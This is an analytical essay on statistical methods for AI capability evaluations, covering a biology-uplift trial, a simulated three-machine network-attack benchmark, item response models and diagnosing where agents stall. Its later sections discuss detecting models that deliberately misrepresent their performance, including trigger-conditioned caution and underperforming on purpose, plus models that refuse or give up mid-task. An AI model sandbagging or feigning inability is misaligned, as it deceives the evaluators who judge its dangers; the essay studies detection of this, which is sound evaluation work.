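Researchers have used an ordinal model of this kind to study whether AI helps people with biological work that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received protocols or technical help, and the staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

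The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Among the individual tasks, cell culture showed the clearest difference, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059).

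Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They then fitted a cumulative logit model to each task separately. It has the same form as the graded response model, but with a group effect β in place of individual ability:

log odds of getting at least to step k = β × group − δₖ

Here, "group" is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others. The probability that β was positive ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This suggests that AI helped people get further, though the step-by-step analysis was exploratory and none of the tasks gives conclusive evidence.

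The model also assumes that AI improves the odds of success by the same factor at every step, which the DNA task gives reason to doubt. The published rates imply that 22 people in the AI group and 18 in the internet group reached its intermediate milestone, but only 12 and 14 finished. The odds of reaching the milestone were about 1.3 times as high with AI access, while the overall odds of finishing were about 0.8 times as high. Among those who reached the milestone, 55% of the AI group and 78% of the internet group went on to finish, so a sequential analysis would place the difference after the milestone. Chance could explain this gap because the numbers are small, but a single β would hide it even in a much larger trial.

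Transcripts from the trial suggest that wrong advice from the language models may explain the AI group's weak finish. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, also found frequent wrong advice and reports that newer models' advice is more accurate. The trial's estimates therefore apply to models from mid-2025.

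The virus task shows how much the results depend on how unreached steps are treated. Participants could attempt it only after succeeding at cell culture. Among all participants, about 18% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group succeeded at the virus task, a ratio of 1.5. Among those who had passed cell culture, the rates were 26% and 21%, a ratio of 1.2. The first comparison preserves random assignment and measures the effect of AI on the whole sequence of steps through the virus task. The second is closer to the effect on the virus task itself, but the groups are no longer strictly comparable. If AI helped some weaker participants pass cell culture, they would lower the AI group's success rate on the virus task and make AI's effect on that task look smaller than it was.

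Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a task's difficulty from the effects of its prerequisites, its release date and participants' choices about what to attempt. The published rates for their virus task imply that 14 people in the AI group met the final standard but only 10 met the intermediate one, so at least four succeeded without passing the milestone that was meant to come first. The team had lowered the final standard after the trial, before learning who was in which group, which may explain some of these cases. The team also used an easier version of the intermediate standard for its step-by-step analysis.

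Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in a computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study measured the accuracy of answers across eight sets of tasks, so it can't show where models would stop helping in a laboratory process that people have to carry through from one stage to the next.

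## A worked analysis of a three-step attack benchmark

RangeBench, which *RangeFactory* introduced in August 2026, has enough published detail to try these ideas on real agents. It consists of 1,148 simulated company networks, each with three machines that an agent has to break into. A program checks an objective on each machine. The agent can't reach the next machine until it controls the one before, so the chain is strictly gated and the sequential model applies.

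The researchers built networks from 287 distinct chains, each at four sizes, from about 7 visible machines to about 50. The extra machines play no part in the intended attack. The researchers also varied how much they told the agent. At the lowest level, it got the entry address and the goal. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest also included the services to attack, their known vulnerabilities, and the necessary credentials.

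Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna each made one run on every network at every level, and each run was limited to 300 turns and one hour. *RangeFactory* reports the results as percentages. The step rates, logits and mixtures of runs below are new calculations from those percentages.

### Where the runs stopped

With full information, Kimi K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. These rates can't be compared as scores on three separate questions, because four in five of the runs that missed the third objective had already failed at an earlier step. Among the runs that reached the first objective, 64.2/73.8 = 87.0% went on to the second, and 55.7/64.2 = 86.8% of those went on to the third. Of all runs, 26.2% failed at step 1, 9.6% at step 2 and 8.5% at step 3.

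| Model | Passed step 1 | Passed step 2, of runs that tried it | Passed step 3, of runs that tried it | Completed the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 79% | 83% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 77% | 81% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 70% | 76% | 23.5% |

The researchers state the second-objective rate only for Kimi K3, but we can calculate it for the other models from the average share of the chain that each completed. For GLM-5.2 that share was 51.2%, so its rates for the three objectives must add up to three times that, or 153.6%. Subtracting the published rates for the first and third objectives, 62.8% and 41.2%, leaves 49.6% for the second.

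*RangeFactory* puts more weight on a different figure. Of the runs that got inside, 24.5% to 47.0% failed to finish, depending on the model. That is a fair reason not to judge a model by its entry rate alone, but it isn't evidence that the later steps are harder than the first. Those runs still had two steps to pass, and if both had been as hard as step 1, 46% to 80% of the runs would have failed.

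### Why the surviving runs aren't typical

Success rates can rise along a chain of equally hard steps if weak runs drop out early, as in the earlier example of runs with good and bad plans. So step 1 may not be the hardest, even though it looks that way in the table.

Such a mix could explain Kimi K3's whole pattern of results. If 15% of its runs had no chance of passing any step and the other 85% had an 87% chance of passing each one, they would reach the three objectives at rates within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones. For Luna, a mix fits about as well if 51% of runs have a 77% chance at each step and the other 49% have a 10% chance. Similar mixes fit the other two models.

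Some runs plausibly had no chance from the start, because the researchers counted refusals as failures. A model that refused would have failed at step 1, however easy that step was. Coding refusals as "never attempted" would remove this confusion, but the published percentages don't separate refusals from other failures.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. The rate can fall even if each prisoner's risk stays constant, because prisoners at high risk tend to reoffend early, leaving a group with a lower average risk.

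A similar decline appears in data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord discusses Gus Hamilton's analysis of these data. Hamilton fitted a curve with a parameter k, which is below 1 when the risk of failure falls over the course of a task. It was below 1 for every model, and mostly near 0.6. Ord finds this convincing evidence against a constant risk. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would also produce a k below 1, so the result doesn't establish that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

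Selection also distorts comparisons between models. In logits, Kimi K3's lead over Luna is 1.26 at step 1, 1.06 at step 2 and 0.72 at step 3. Luna lost more than half its runs at step 1, so its remaining runs are a more select group than Kimi K3's. This can shrink the lead even if the models differ just as much in the skills that the later steps require. In the mixtures above, nearly all the runs that attempt step 3 are strong ones, whose chance of passing is 87% for Kimi K3 and 77% for Luna. Those chances are 0.69 logits apart, close to the observed gap, even though all three steps are equally hard for each model in the mixtures.

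Education researchers met the same puzzle when they found that family background mattered less at each higher stage of schooling. Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, argue that the intuitive explanation rests on arbitrary assumptions about how pupils' unobserved traits are distributed. In medicine, *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (2022) shows that when a treatment affects some people more than others, comparing risks among survivors can make the treatment seem more beneficial than it is. Vaupel and Yashin give examples in which a disadvantaged group appears to have lower mortality at old ages than the other group because its frailest members have already died. A weaker model could in principle overtake a stronger one at step 3 for the same reason.

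The time limit has the opposite effect. A run that reaches step 3 has already used part of its hour, and the median Kimi K3 run took 44.6 minutes in total. Later steps may therefore look harder than they would if the agent started them with a full hour. The published rates don't show which distortion is larger.

A better formula wouldn't settle it either. *Values and limitations of statistical models*, which deals with sequential models of schooling, concludes that every statistical remedy needs more data or more assumptions. For an attack chain, the most useful additional data would come from prepared starts, which the RangeBench runs did not include. The researchers may already have some useful data, though, because each vulnerability appears about four times on average across the 287 chains. If the same vulnerability is sometimes at step 1 and sometimes at step 3, an analyst could compare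 how well models exploit it at each step.

### What information is worth

An evaluator can make a scenario easier by giving the agent more information. Measuring the effect in logits lets the evaluator compare it with the difference between models. Kimi K3's success rate with full information was 55.7%, which is ln(55.7/44.3) = 0.23 logits. With only the entry address it was 15.4%, or −1.70 logits, so full information added 1.93 logits.

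| Model | Entry address only | With map | Full information | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 40.3 | 1.93 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 30.4 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 28.1 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 19.0 | 1.87 |

The map accounts for only 0.32 to 0.41 logits of each gain. The rest of each gain (1.61, 1.39, 1.45 and 1.47 logits) comes from naming the services and vulnerabilities and supplying credentials.

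Full information multiplies every model's odds of completing the chain by about six or seven. The gains are therefore nearly equal in logits, although Kimi K3's gain in percentage points is twice Luna's.

Under full information, the best and worst models differ by 1.41 logits. Providing that information had a larger effect than this on every model. Luna completed 23.5% of chains with full information, more than Kimi K3 did with the map. A reader who didn't know that the two models had received different instructions would wrongly rank Luna above Kimi K3.

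The choice of models affects how large the scenario's effect looks compared with the effect of the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, cheap member of its family. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Kimi K3's developer placed it a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Including those two stronger models would probably have widened the gap between the best and worst models.

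Full information helped more at some steps than at others. *RangeFactory* also reports what share of its Kimi K3 runs completed none, some or all of the chain. With only the entry address, 46% of these runs passed step 1, and a third of those finished. With full information, 74% passed step 1, and three quarters of those finished. The gain is 1.18 logits at step 1 and, if steps 2 and 3 were equally hard, about 1.6 at each of them. This makes sense because agents given only the entry address knew where to find the first machine but had to search for the others. Changing the instructions therefore changed how hard the steps were relative to one another, as well as how hard the chain was overall.

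Similar hints helped much less on another benchmark. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight networks with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys. Its three levels of information were close to RangeBench's: the entry address, then the layout of the network, then specific vulnerabilities and hints. GPT-5.5 improved from 31.7% to 46.3%, a gain of 0.62 logits. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues checked each compromised machine separately instead of requiring a complete chain. Still, a gain a third the size of RangeBench's suggests that evaluators can't measure a hint's effect on one benchmark and assume it will be the same on another. Some of the networks in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* also had active defences, which an agent can't get past just by knowing a machine's weakness.

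### Larger networks

Under full information, increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered success by 0.43 logits for Kimi K3, 0.42 for GLM-5.2, 0.45 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 0.54 for Luna. Making the network much larger therefore reduced success less than withholding information did.

These shifts are also similar across models, but that is no reason to prefer logits to percentages. The drops were even more uniform in percentage points, at 10.6, 10.1, 10.3 and 9.8. Most of the rates lie between 20% and 60%, where the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so shifts that are similar in one unit are also similar in the other. The information results are a better test because they include rates as low as 4.5%.

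The one-hour limit may explain part of the drop. Median running times rose by 71% to 84% between the smallest and largest networks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's median reached 63.7 minutes. The recorded times include some delays that didn't count towards the limit, but many runs must have come close to it. With more time, agents might have searched the larger networks and still finished.

The figures for network size also need checking against the raw records. Each size has 287 runs per model, so chance alone should scatter the drops from one size to the next by a percentage point or more, yet all twelve drops are between 3.2 and 3.7 points. Kimi K3's 60.8% on the smallest networks isn't possible with 287 runs, since 174 successes would give 60.6% and 175 would give 61.0%. Each size should count equally towards a model's overall rate, but Luna's rates at the four sizes average 24.1% and its published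 overall rate is 23.5%. A few missing runs could explain the impossible percentage but not the 0.6-point difference in Luna's average. Until these discrepancies are resolved, small differences in the benchmark's results deserve little weight.

### What near-constant shifts support

The Rasch model predicts shifts of this kind, because making a scenario easier should raise every model's log-odds by the same amount. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calls the general property by its usual name, specific objectivity, which means that the difference in difficulty between two items is the same whichever suitable group of respondents takes them.

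Leaving out one model, Luna, gives one test of the prediction. For the other three models, full information raised success by an average of 1.85 logits over the entry address alone. Adding that gain to Luna's result with the entry address alone predicts a success rate of 23.1% with full information, close to the actual 23.5%. Adding their average gain in percentage points instead predicts 37.4%. The gap between Kimi K3 and Luna was also fairly stable, at 1.35 logits with the entry address, 1.27 with the map and 1.41 with full information. The gap would have changed if one level of information had separated strong models from weak ones much more sharply than the others, as the two-parameter model allows.

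That is decent evidence for placing these four models and three levels of information on one scale, with the whole chain as a single item. It is weaker evidence about the steps, because a constant shift for the chain doesn't imply a constant shift at each step. If a chain consists of three equally hard and independent steps, each step's success rate is the cube root of the chain's. On that assumption, full information raised the success rate at each step by 1.39 logits for Kimi K3, 1.16 for GLM-5.2, 1.18 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 1.07 for Luna.

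Averaging over networks of unequal difficulty also makes the shifts look smaller. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of success on half the networks (−2 logits) and an 88% chance on the rest (+2 logits), for an average of 50%. A hint worth 2 logits on every network would raise the two rates to 50% and 98%. The average would rise to 74%, a gain of only 1.05 logits. The value of full information on any one RangeBench network is therefore probably larger than the 1.76 to 1.93 logits in the averages, and those figures would not necessarily hold for a benchmark with a different spread of difficulty.

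The close agreement between the models is also probably partly luck. The four models' gains lie within 0.18 logits of each other, but the sampling error on Luna's gain is about ±0.3 logits if all 1,148 networks count as independent, and up to ±0.6 if the four versions of each chain count as one. Some of this error cancels when the models are compared, because they all faced the same networks.

The researchers are cautious about their rankings for a similar reason. They treat the 287 chains as the independent units and calculate a worst-case margin of 16 percentage points for the difference between two models. Neighbours in the ranking are 14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points apart, so their order isn't secure by that standard, but Kimi K3's 32-point lead over Luna is secure. With only four models, ranked in the same order at every level, there is also little chance of finding one with an unusual profile,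 such as a model that is good at searching networks and poor at using known vulnerabilities.

All the vulnerabilities in RangeBench are public, which limits what we can conclude from the information results. A model may have seen a vulnerability in training, so naming it may prompt the model to recall a known attack. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Models with similar training data could all benefit by about the same amount, and the shift could be much smaller for newly discovered vulnerabilities.

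Finally, with only one run per network, we can't tell a hard network from an unlucky attempt. Liu and colleagues ran each agent three times in the web-attack part of their benchmark. GPT-5.5, the most consistent agent, found 31 vulnerabilities in total, but only 17 in more than one run. On the internal networks, Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth place on the single-run score and came second when they averaged three runs. RangeBench's totals are steadier because they cover far more networks, but its result for any one network is just as uncertain.

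With repeated runs, analysts can place both individual tasks and models on the scale. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to results from eleven agents that attempted each of 250 security tasks four times. It estimates that the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks. That interval is wide even with 44 attempts per task, and RangeBench has only four attempts per network at each level of information.

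The researchers collected two full-information Kimi K3 runs for each network, so an easy next step is to compare them. If the model stops at step 1 on the same networks both times, the early failures come mainly from hard networks. If it stops there on mostly different networks, the failures come from something that varies between attempts, such as a bad plan or an occasional refusal.

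## Fitting the scale with few models and checking the fit

School examiners fit item response models to the answers of thousands of pupils. A dangerous capability evaluation may have only ten AI models with ten runs each, so its analysts have to rely more on assumptions. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the error in an item's parameters falls with the square root of the number of respondents. By that rule, 1,000 respondents would give a difficulty estimate only ten times as precise as ten would. The rule comes from samples of at least 100, so with ten respondents the error could be larger than it predicts.

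### A hundred runs of ten models

Suppose ten models each attempt one milestone in ten runs from a prepared start. They reach it 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 times, or 50 times in 100 runs. The uncertainty around that 50% success rate depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| How often would these same ten models reach it in new runs? | 42% to 58% |
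| How often would other models of this kind reach it? | 25% to 75% |
| (Treating the 100 runs as 100 unrelated respondents) | 40% to 60% |

A difficulty scale is meant for placing untested models, so the wide interval is the relevant one. For that purpose, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Even unlimited runs of the same ten models would narrow the interval only to about 27% to 73%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few models. Counting repeated measurements as separate subjects is a mistake statisticians call pseudo-replication.

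### Separating runs from models

If half the models always pass a password step and the rest never do, its success rate is 50%. A scanning step that every model passes in half its runs has the same rate, but only the password step separates strong models from weak ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to make a similar distinction among benchmark questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, gives the example of two question sets on which language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logic questions, more of the variation came from differences between repeated attempts at the same question.

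For an attack chain, a hierarchical model can split ability into two parts:

chance that run r of model m reaches milestone k = σ(θₘ + uᵣ − bₖ)

Here θₘ is the model's usual ability, and uᵣ is how far one run is above or below it, perhaps because the agent began with a good or bad plan. The analyst assumes that the models' abilities scatter around a common average with standard deviation τ, and that runs scatter around their model's ability with standard deviation ω. Estimating τ and ω requires several milestones per run, because a single result can't show whether the whole run was good or the agent was lucky at that step.

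This structure also moves each model's estimate toward the group average, especially when the model has few runs. Suppose the other models average 0 with τ = 1, and runs of the same model don't differ in ability. A new model reaches a milestone of difficulty 0 in nine of ten runs. Its most probable ability is 1.24 logits, which implies a success rate of 78% instead of the observed 90%. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the implied rate is 88%.

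Pulling each model's estimate toward the group average keeps evaluators from mistaking luck for ability. But it would also understate the ability of a model far ahead of its predecessors, the kind of model these evaluations largely exist to catch. Evaluators should publish the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates. They can also let the group average rise with release date, so that the adjustment doesn't pull a new model's estimate toward those of older models.

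AISI has built software for such analyses that is designed to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation (*HiBayES*; Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Luettgau and colleagues warn that methods that ignore grouping produce overconfident conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

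### Milestones that every model passes or fails

Suppose a model with ability 0 reaches a milestone in all ten runs. The probability of that result is 28% if the milestone's difficulty is −2, 83% if it is −4 and 98% if it is −6. A lower difficulty always fits better, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity. For the same reason, the estimated difficulty of a milestone that no model reaches is infinite, and so is the estimated ability of a model that passes everything. Estimated discrimination can also become infinite when a milestone perfectly separates stronger models from weaker ones, which can easily happen by chance with ten models.

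Analysts usually fix this with a prior, a probability distribution they choose before seeing the data to describe which values are plausible. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but when there are no failures it also largely determines the estimate. For the ten successes above, a prior centred on 0 gives a difficulty of −1.63 if its standard deviation is 1 and −3.28 if it is 3.

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) found the same problem in a multiple-choice test. One question was answered correctly by 92.4% of people, which left too few wrong answers to estimate the chance of guessing it, so the estimate followed the prior. The paper recommends always publishing the prior and a check of how much the result depends on it.

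An evaluator can also use the ten successes to report an upper bound on the milestone's difficulty. With 95% confidence, the model's success rate is at least 74%, so the difficulty is below about −1.05.

Benchmark researchers often drop items on which models' results barely differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all models had the same result, and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, removed those with almost no variation. A benchmark with a thousand questions loses little information this way, but an attack chain has few milestones, so one that no model reaches should stay in the report with a lower bound on its difficulty.

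Ability estimates near the maximum score need similar care. Spagliardi and colleagues tested 77 models on one benchmark of 1,000 prompts. They found that 67 scored above 95%, with fitted abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06, and they present this spread as detail that the raw scores don't show. Some of it may reflect real differences, but a score of 99.9% means one unsafe reply in 1,000, so the highest ability estimates depend on a few replies and on the prior.

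### How many parameters to estimate

The two-parameter model estimates a separate discrimination for each milestone, which takes a lot of data. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fitted this model to 24 language models. It estimated two numbers per question from 24 pass-or-fail results and relied on priors to keep the results stable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable these estimates can be. They randomly split their language models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and checked how much discrimination the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept in the other. Without priors, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With priors on discrimination and difficulty, they kept 68% and 76%. Much of the apparent discrimination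 was therefore due to chance, even though the full study had 192 models.

They still preferred the two-parameter model because statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. BIC, a stricter criterion that penalizes extra parameters, favoured equal discrimination on seven. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty rather than to equal discrimination being realistic. With only ten models, it makes sense to fix discrimination, or to use a prior that allows only small differences, because the individual estimates would be mostly noise.

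Analysts can also reduce the effective number of parameters by pooling related milestones. For example, they can assume that the difficulties of five steps involving stolen passwords come from one distribution, rather than estimating each difficulty independently. The estimates for steps with few attempts then also use data from the other steps.

Each ability and difficulty estimate needs an interval, but comparing intervals by eye can mislead. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent when one interval lies inside the other. Suppose one model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and another in 70 of 100. With a uniform prior on the success rate, their intervals are about 31% to 83% and 60% to 78%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the model with ten runs could be far better or far worse. It is safer to estimate the difference between the two models directly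 and report an interval for that difference.

### One ability or several

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ran the largest test so far of whether safety benchmarks measure one trait. They used 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks, with one reply per prompt from each model. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

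The factor for refusal strictness shows why a single score would mislead. Models that did well on HarmBench, which gives credit for refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model could therefore gain on one benchmark and lose on the other just by refusing more often.

The evidence against a single factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. The researchers also fitted the individual prompts directly and tested the result on models left out of the fit. Adding a second factor improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fit predicts new results, by 14,718. A third added 6,794 and a fourth only 2,286. BIC was best with two factors, and the researchers' firm conclusion is that there are at least two.

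An evaluator with ten models can't repeat this analysis. If two groups of milestones correlated at 0.6 across ten models, the 95% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.89, so the underlying skills could be unrelated or nearly identical. With 134 models, the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.70.

The eight benchmarks also contain no attack chains, so the study demonstrates a method but provides no direct evidence of how many abilities a chain requires.

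### Improbable patterns of success

A scale can fit most models and still misrepresent one of them. Person-fit statistics look for respondents whose pattern of successes is improbable given their estimated ability. A common one is

l_z = (log-probability of the observed pattern − its expected value) ÷ its standard deviation

Suppose four milestones, each with a prepared start, have difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model that reaches two of them has an estimated ability of 0 in the Rasch model, whichever two they are. If it reached the two easiest, l_z is 0.9. If it reached the two hardest, l_z is −4.5, which strongly suggests that something other than ability affected the results.

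Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to detect models that deliberately misrepresented themselves on 196 HarmBench prompts. The researchers told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some instructions applied to every prompt, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the cut-off at −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models.

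| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every prompt | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The detection rate was low for models that acted cautiously on every prompt, because they look like ordinary cautious models. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier, honest estimate caught 84% of those cases, but evaluators have no earlier estimate for a new model. The researchers also note that models trained to deceive may be harder to catch than models following instructions. Their models pretended to be safer than they were, whereas a capability evaluator would worry about a model pretending to be less able.

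The cut-off doesn't work for short chains. In the four-milestone example, a model that reaches the milestones with difficulties of −2 and 1 has an l_z of −0.89, just past the cut-off, but about 20% of honest models that reach two milestones would have a pattern at least this unusual. Full runs of a gated chain provide even less evidence, because every pattern is cumulative. An analyst can at most look for a run that passes a very hard step and then fails a very easy one.

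### The model and its surrounding software

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated a separate ability for each part, using results from four coding benchmarks:

chance of success = σ(θ for the language model + θ for the scaffold − difficulty)

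They tested this on combinations of language model and scaffold that were missing from the data, although each model and scaffold had appeared separately. They measured the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. This was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.949 and 0.935 for a model fitted to all the results.

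These scores are high, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Predicting each task's average success rate, without any information about the agent, already scored 0.852 and 0.839. The formula assumes that a good scaffold helps every language model by the same number of logits. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models for particular scaffolds. They leave partial credit to future work.

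Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide evidence that the assumption already fails in a way that affects rankings. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, where 1 is perfect. On nine agent benchmarks, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying language models. More tasks would hardly help. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a language-model ranking is at most

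V ÷ (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between language models, W is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold limits reliability to 0.5 and four raise the limit to 0.8. An evaluator who runs each model with a single scaffold should therefore say that the scale ranks agents. Claims about the language models themselves require runs with several scaffolds.

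### The theory behind the number

Every method in this section assumes that an unobserved ability produces the results. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026) that this is one theory of capability among several and that evaluators should defend their choice. In a cognitive diagnostic model, for example, a respondent either has or lacks each of several skills, and some versions require every relevant skill for success. Under those versions, an agent that can't plan would nearly always fail a step that needs both planning and hacking. In the usual item response model with two abilities, exceptional hacking skill could make up for poor planning.

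Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven language models on eight tasks. Plain averages and item response theory generally ranked the models similarly. But one model with the same accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning, because under one of them the same failures could be explained by a lack of world knowledge.

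They also object that AI errors aren't random noise, since rewording a question or changing a setting can shift results systematically. More runs with identical instructions won't reveal such a shift, which is a good reason to vary the wording between runs and record which version each run used. The choice of theory is harder to settle with data, because ten models will rarely be enough to rule one out. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which conditions they varied, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

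### Checking the fit

Before interpreting the scale, an analyst can run four checks:

1. **Estimation.** Luettgau and colleagues fit each statistical model with four separate random simulations and check that they agree. Agreement shows that the software found a stable answer, which could still be a poor description of the models.
2. **Residuals.** For each milestone, subtract the number of successes the fit predicts from the number observed. Then simulate many response matrices from the fitted model and see whether the real gaps are unusually large. Repeat this for each developer's models. With 20 milestones, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance.
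3. **Held-out milestones.** Hide some results, refit, and predict them. In a gated chain, hide everything after a chosen point in the run, because a later success would give away the earlier ones. To test whether the scale works for new models, hide all the runs of one model at a time and predict each later milestone from that model's earlier ones. The predictions should beat each milestone's average success rate, or the ability estimates aren't adding anything.
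4. **One factor or several.** Compare a single ability with two or more on the held-out results. Fit to the original data is a poor guide, because extra factors nearly always improve it. Extra factors can also make predictions worse. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, had results from 102 language models and still did better with a separate one-ability scale for each benchmark than with several abilities or one scale for everything. For an attack chain, the equivalent would be separate scales for web and network milestones, with the groups chosen before anyone looks at the results.

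## Finding out why a model stalls

A fitted scale can show a model's usual stall point (the first milestone a run fails to reach), but not why it stalls there. AISI couldn't explain why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, for example. The cause matters for judging danger because fixing a missing skill may take a new generation of models, whereas an attacker could remove some other obstacles the same day with a sentence of advice or a larger budget.

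### Causes and how to tell them apart

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It fails the step from a prepared start, with the information, tools and budget it needs, and also fails an equivalent step |
| The run never reached the point where the ability matters | The log lacks the event that makes the ability usable, and the model succeeds from a prepared start just after that event |
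| One odd step blocks every model | Strong and weak models all fail it, but they pass an equivalent step and can do the later steps from prepared starts |
| The evaluators withheld information | A hint with that information helps more than a neutral message of the same length |
| The agent lacked a working tool | The log contains repeated tool errors, and success rises once the evaluators supply or repair the tool |
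| The budget ran out | The run ended at its limit, and longer runs get further |
| The model refused | The log contains refusals and few real attempts at the step |
| The model stopped early | The run ended with budget left, and the agent gets further when it continues |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Its success depends on what the evaluators tell it about the consequences of a high score |

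Evaluators can reach the first diagnosis only by ruling out the other causes, which all produce the same blank in the response matrix. The second cause, lack of exposure, is easy to overlook. A run has exposure once it reaches the point in a scenario where the ability of interest can first be used. Mythos Preview's early runs on Cooling Tower, for example, had no exposure to the industrial control systems.

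Refusals and early stopping are the easiest causes to find in logs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 logs from nine models that attempted 71 hacking puzzles. About 30% of one model's logs were almost entirely refusals, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks. Three other models gave up less openly. On tasks they didn't solve, they called the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. These models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, whereas a fully engaged agent does so in nearly all of them. The share of messages that use a tool is quick to calculate, and a sudden drop in it partway through a run suggests that the agent has stopped trying.

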